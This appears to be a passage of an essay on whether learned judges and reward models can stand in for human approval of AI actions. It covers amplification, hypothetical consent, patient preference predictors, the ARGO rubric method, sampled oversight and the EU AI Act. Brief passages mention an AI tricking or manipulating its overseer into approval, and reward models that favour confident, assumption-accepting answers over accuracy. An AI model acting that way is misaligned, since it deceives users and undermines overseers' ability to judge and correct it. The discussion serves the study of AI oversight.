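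Reflection may also change Hugh. Christiano worried that a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano preferred to imagine a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions. A few hours wouldn't be enough to interpret an activation. Decades of new science might be enough, but Hugh's priorities could have changed by then, and a model would have to predict his verdict from ratings he gave long before.

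Christiano also wanted Hugh to make Arthur consult the real Hugh now and then when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur would then also ask when he only thinks he knows. This is a sensible precaution, but only for actions Hugh can understand.

### Many imperfect copies

Amplification would give Hugh assistants by training models to answer questions as he would. Critics of amplification accept that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. A learned copy is only approximate, though, and its trustworthiness depends largely on how it differs from the original. A copy that is slightly less clever than Hugh may be harmless, but one that merely seems like him in conversation could differ in any way that the people talking to it wouldn't notice.

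Small differences also matter more when many copies work together. Suppose a verdict combines answers from 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of answering differently from Hugh. If these errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer differs from his. One such answer in a thousand may do no harm, but training a system to win the copies' approval would push it toward the questions they get wrong, so the errors that mattered wouldn't be random.

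The critics doubt that even exact copies would be enough, because no copy sees the whole problem. A thousand kind people could each carry out one step of a long calculation and together run a program that none of them understands. Their kindness would affect the result only if one of them understood enough to object.

Defenders of amplification reply that they never relied on exact copies. They think that a system becomes dangerous when something in it searches for harmful results, and that imperfect copies without such a search would be less competent but not hostile. They also propose that a more capable overseer examine each system's internal workings for hidden side effects, which they admit is hard. This reply is reasonable about safety but less convincing about approval, since a group of harmless but imperfect copies could still reach verdicts that Hugh would reject. The proposed examination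 also requires someone to judge unreadable states.

One can reject amplification and still want approval-directed agents. People sometimes behave like such agents. Someone who admires an honest teacher may refuse to tell a lie that nobody would discover, because she imagines what the teacher would think of it. She wouldn't trick the teacher into praising her honesty either, because the teacher she imagines disapproves of the trick while she is considering it. An AI system that checked its plans against a model of its present overseer might avoid manipulating that overseer for a similar reason.

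This example suggests that approval can guide a capable mind from within, but it doesn't show how to build a machine that works this way. The imagined teacher may drift away from the real one, with nothing to correct her. She also has no opinion about plans that involve ideas the real teacher never learned. Both problems are severe for activations.

### Does anyone still have to be asked?

Some researchers who study how to combine human and AI judgment think some human input will always be needed, because people are by definition the source of information about human values. If nobody would endorse an action even after careful discussion and with good help, the action isn't in line with human values, however highly a model rates it.

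One objection is that a good enough model could predict what a committee would decide about an AI system's proposal. If the prediction were accurate, the meeting would add nothing, and a real committee might be easier to manipulate than a predicted one. Skeptics also doubt that more discussion makes people more accurate, because people's conclusions depend on which arguments they happen to read and how those arguments are framed.

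The researchers answer that nobody could tell whether the predictions were accurate without asking real people, and that people's values change. This is a stronger argument than the one from definition. The definition implies that a correct verdict must match what people value, but a model could in principle produce such a verdict without consulting them, and developers would need to consult people only to find out whether it had. For activations, consulting people doesn't provide this check, so a developer would have only a prediction that people would approve.

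### A contract nobody signed

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters that someone would have agreed. The political philosopher John Rawls defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

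Dworkin imagines two poker players who find mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand and says the other would have agreed before the game to do so in such a case. Dworkin thinks the real argument is that the rule is fair and sensible, and that an agreement nobody made adds nothing to it. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns it is valuable, and a court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

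If Dworkin is right, a developer who predicts that nurses would approve a plan should rely on their reasons for approving it, such as that it treats the sickest patients first. Anyone can assess those reasons. When the plan is in a state nobody can read, the developer can't give the reasons and has only the predicted approval, which Dworkin thought was not a sufficient argument by itself.

His objection to hypothetical consent applies only to rules that seem to need people's actual agreement, such as principles a state enforces, as Stark (2000) points out in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*. Few people think that the duty not to harm others binds only those who agreed to it. A philosopher can therefore use hypothetical consent to work out what morality requires without suggesting that anyone has consented. Similarly, approval on reflection could be a good target for a judge to estimate,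 even if the estimate doesn't count as permission.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, also thinks that what people would agree to can matter, at least as evidence, as it does for someone who asks what Jesus would do. Enoch distinguishes two things people want from autonomy, which are sovereignty, or having the final say, and nonalienation, or living by one's deepest commitments. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation but not with sovereignty. By this reasoning, a judge that matched people's considered values could keep an AI system from imposing foreign values on them, but they still wouldn't have had a say.

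### The patient who can't answer

Dworkin allowed that hypothetical consent matters in exceptional cases, such as when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. Whether the man would consent to a transfusion matters because he was already inclined toward that decision when the doctor had to make it. Medical ethicists now dispute whether a statistical model's prediction may stand in for the consent of patients like him.

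Doctors often ask a relative to decide as the patient would have decided, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives predict the patient's choice only slightly better than chance, even under ideal research conditions.

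*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) proposed a statistical tool that could either inform a relative's decision or replace the relative. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed a formal proposal in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), they wanted to survey many people about their characteristics, values, experiences and what they would choose in imagined medical situations. A model would then predict an unconscious patient's choice from the choices of similar people.

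Critics object that such a prediction fails to respect the patient even when it is correct. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) summarizes their view that decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or social class. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a language model trained on the patient's own material, such as health records, emails and questionnaire answers. Some critics still object that a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a daughter remembers that her father refused a certain treatment, doctors can respect his wish even if she never understood his reasons.

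People may also care how others make decisions for them. A patient might accept a prediction from her medical questionnaire but not one from her social media posts. Earp and colleagues therefore want people to say in advance whether doctors may use a predictor, what data it may use, and how much weight it should have against a relative's opinion. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that relatives should determine how decisions are made.

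For learned judges too, a correct prediction doesn't settle whether anyone may act on it, and people can reasonably object to the method as well as the result. Validation also looks similar at first. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that nobody can confirm a prediction for a patient who can't answer. The patient may have left no record and may die, or may recover with different views. They recommend testing predictors on people who can still state their choices. They cite an early prototype by other researchers that was up to 70.6% accurate, which matches or exceeds typical estimates of relatives' accuracy.

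But the patient once had views about living on machines or risking surgery, and healthy people can say what they would choose. Nobody has ever had a view about an activation vector, so there is no earlier preference to recover, and no group of people can read activations and supply the answers for a test.

A better comparison may be a patient who agrees before an operation that the surgeon should remove any cancer. The patient has no opinion about the particular cells on the pathologist's slide. Similarly, people can decide in advance that they don't want an AI system to deceive them, and leave a judge to find the activations that represent deception. Because they have already approved the rule, the judge is only answering a factual question, and its answer needs to be accurate but doesn't need anyone's consent.

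This works only if the rule covers the case. Suppose the hospital's system finds a new way to trade one patient's comfort against another's recovery. If the judge decides whether the trade is acceptable, it makes a value judgment that no person has made. The same happens if the activation represents something people have no concept for, because none of their rules covers it.

### Turning a score into a rubric

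People can approve a rule only if they know what it is, and a reward model outputs only a score. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to recover readable rules from the scores. The method, ARGO, searches for a written rubric that leads an LLM judge to make the same choices as the reward model.

A language model writes candidate rubrics. An LLM judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers, and a rubric scores well if the judge's preferences are close to the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then trains the rubric writer to write more rubrics like the best ones, and ARGO rewrites the writer's prompt to include lessons from the last round. The process repeats many times.

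ARGO measures closeness with the KL divergence, which researchers also use to track how far training moves a policy. If the reward model gives answer A an 80% chance of being preferred, a rubric's penalty is about 0.03 if it leads the judge to assign 70%, and about 0.53 if it leads the judge to assign 30%.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubrics for the ordinary users' model rewarded a confident tone and accepting the user's assumptions. They also gave high marks to concrete results such as code or lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. The experts' rubrics put more weight on following instructions exactly, and penalized invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. Some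 of this contrast may be because the two groups saw different prompts and answers. A third reward model, for web page design, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons didn't work.

These rubrics let people reconsider what their choices have taught a model. A user might pick the more confident answer every time and still object to a written rule that ranks confidence above accuracy. A user who only compares pairs of answers never gets the chance to reject that rule.

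On new comparisons from the ordinary users' data, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate, while those trained on the users' own labels were about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model's labels worked better because they smooth out inconsistencies in the users' choices. But in their main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means the same here, rubrics trained on that model's labels had a built-in advantage, and the comparison doesn't show that they describe the users better. The rubric and the reward model would also disagree on nearly one pair in four, and people who approved the rubric would not have approved the reward model's choices in those cases.

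A developer could avoid this mismatch by discarding the reward model and training with the rubric and its LLM judge. People could then edit the rubric the judge is told to follow. However, Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such edits would remove an unwanted preference or improve the trained system. ARGO also needs a judge that can apply the rubric to the items it compares. An LLM judge can check an essay for accuracy, but to judge an activation it would have to grade a translation of it, which may be wrong.

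### The power to say no

Another way to restore the connection to human approval is to have people keep reviewing a sample of cases. In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano imagines an overseer who reviews a small fraction of a system's actions before the system carries them out. Since any action might be reviewed, the system chooses each one to get the best rating if it is reviewed. The overseer's real verdicts can therefore influence thousands of actions the overseer never sees.

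The overseer may still misunderstand the highest-rated actions, so Christiano suggests getting help from other AI systems, for example by having two of them argue for different actions. With activations, the overseer can't judge the sampled item at all. People can still audit what the system did afterward, or test the judge on planted flaws. These checks help people decide whether to keep using the judge, but they don't count as approval of individual activations.

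A decision to stop using a learned judge means little unless people can act on it. If a judge labels ten million activations a day and no other method can, switching it off would stop the whole project, so its owners may be very reluctant to do it. Withdrawing the judge also doesn't undo its effects on systems already trained on its labels. To make withdrawal practical, a developer would need to record which labels trained which system, keep earlier versions, and decide in advance what evidence would be enough to stop.

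European law gives some overseers a power of this kind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and be able to disregard or reverse its output or stop the system. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

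A judge that a developer uses only to train models would probably not count as a high-risk system by itself, but a judge built into a medical device could be part of such a system. The system's overseer could have a working stop button and still not know when to press it. To interpret the judge's scores correctly, the overseer would need to know how often they are wrong, and nobody can directly measure that for states no person can inspect.

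The law also leaves open whose approval matters. A hospital's board can adopt a learned judge and its staff can oversee it, but the patients live with the results. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it use it rightfully. Good performance doesn't guarantee that belief. Social media companies gave far more people a way to publish their views, yet the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify its having so much power.

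Where explaining every output isn't feasible, Abiri allows an organization to instead publish stable principles for what its system should and shouldn't do, give people short, plain-language reasons for important decisions, and let them challenge the results. A hospital could do all of this even if no one could read the system's activations. A patient could learn which rule the judge was supposed to enforce, see how the judge did on cases people could check, and ask for a review. The reviewer would have to look at evidence other than the activations, such as the patient's records and the treatment the system chose.
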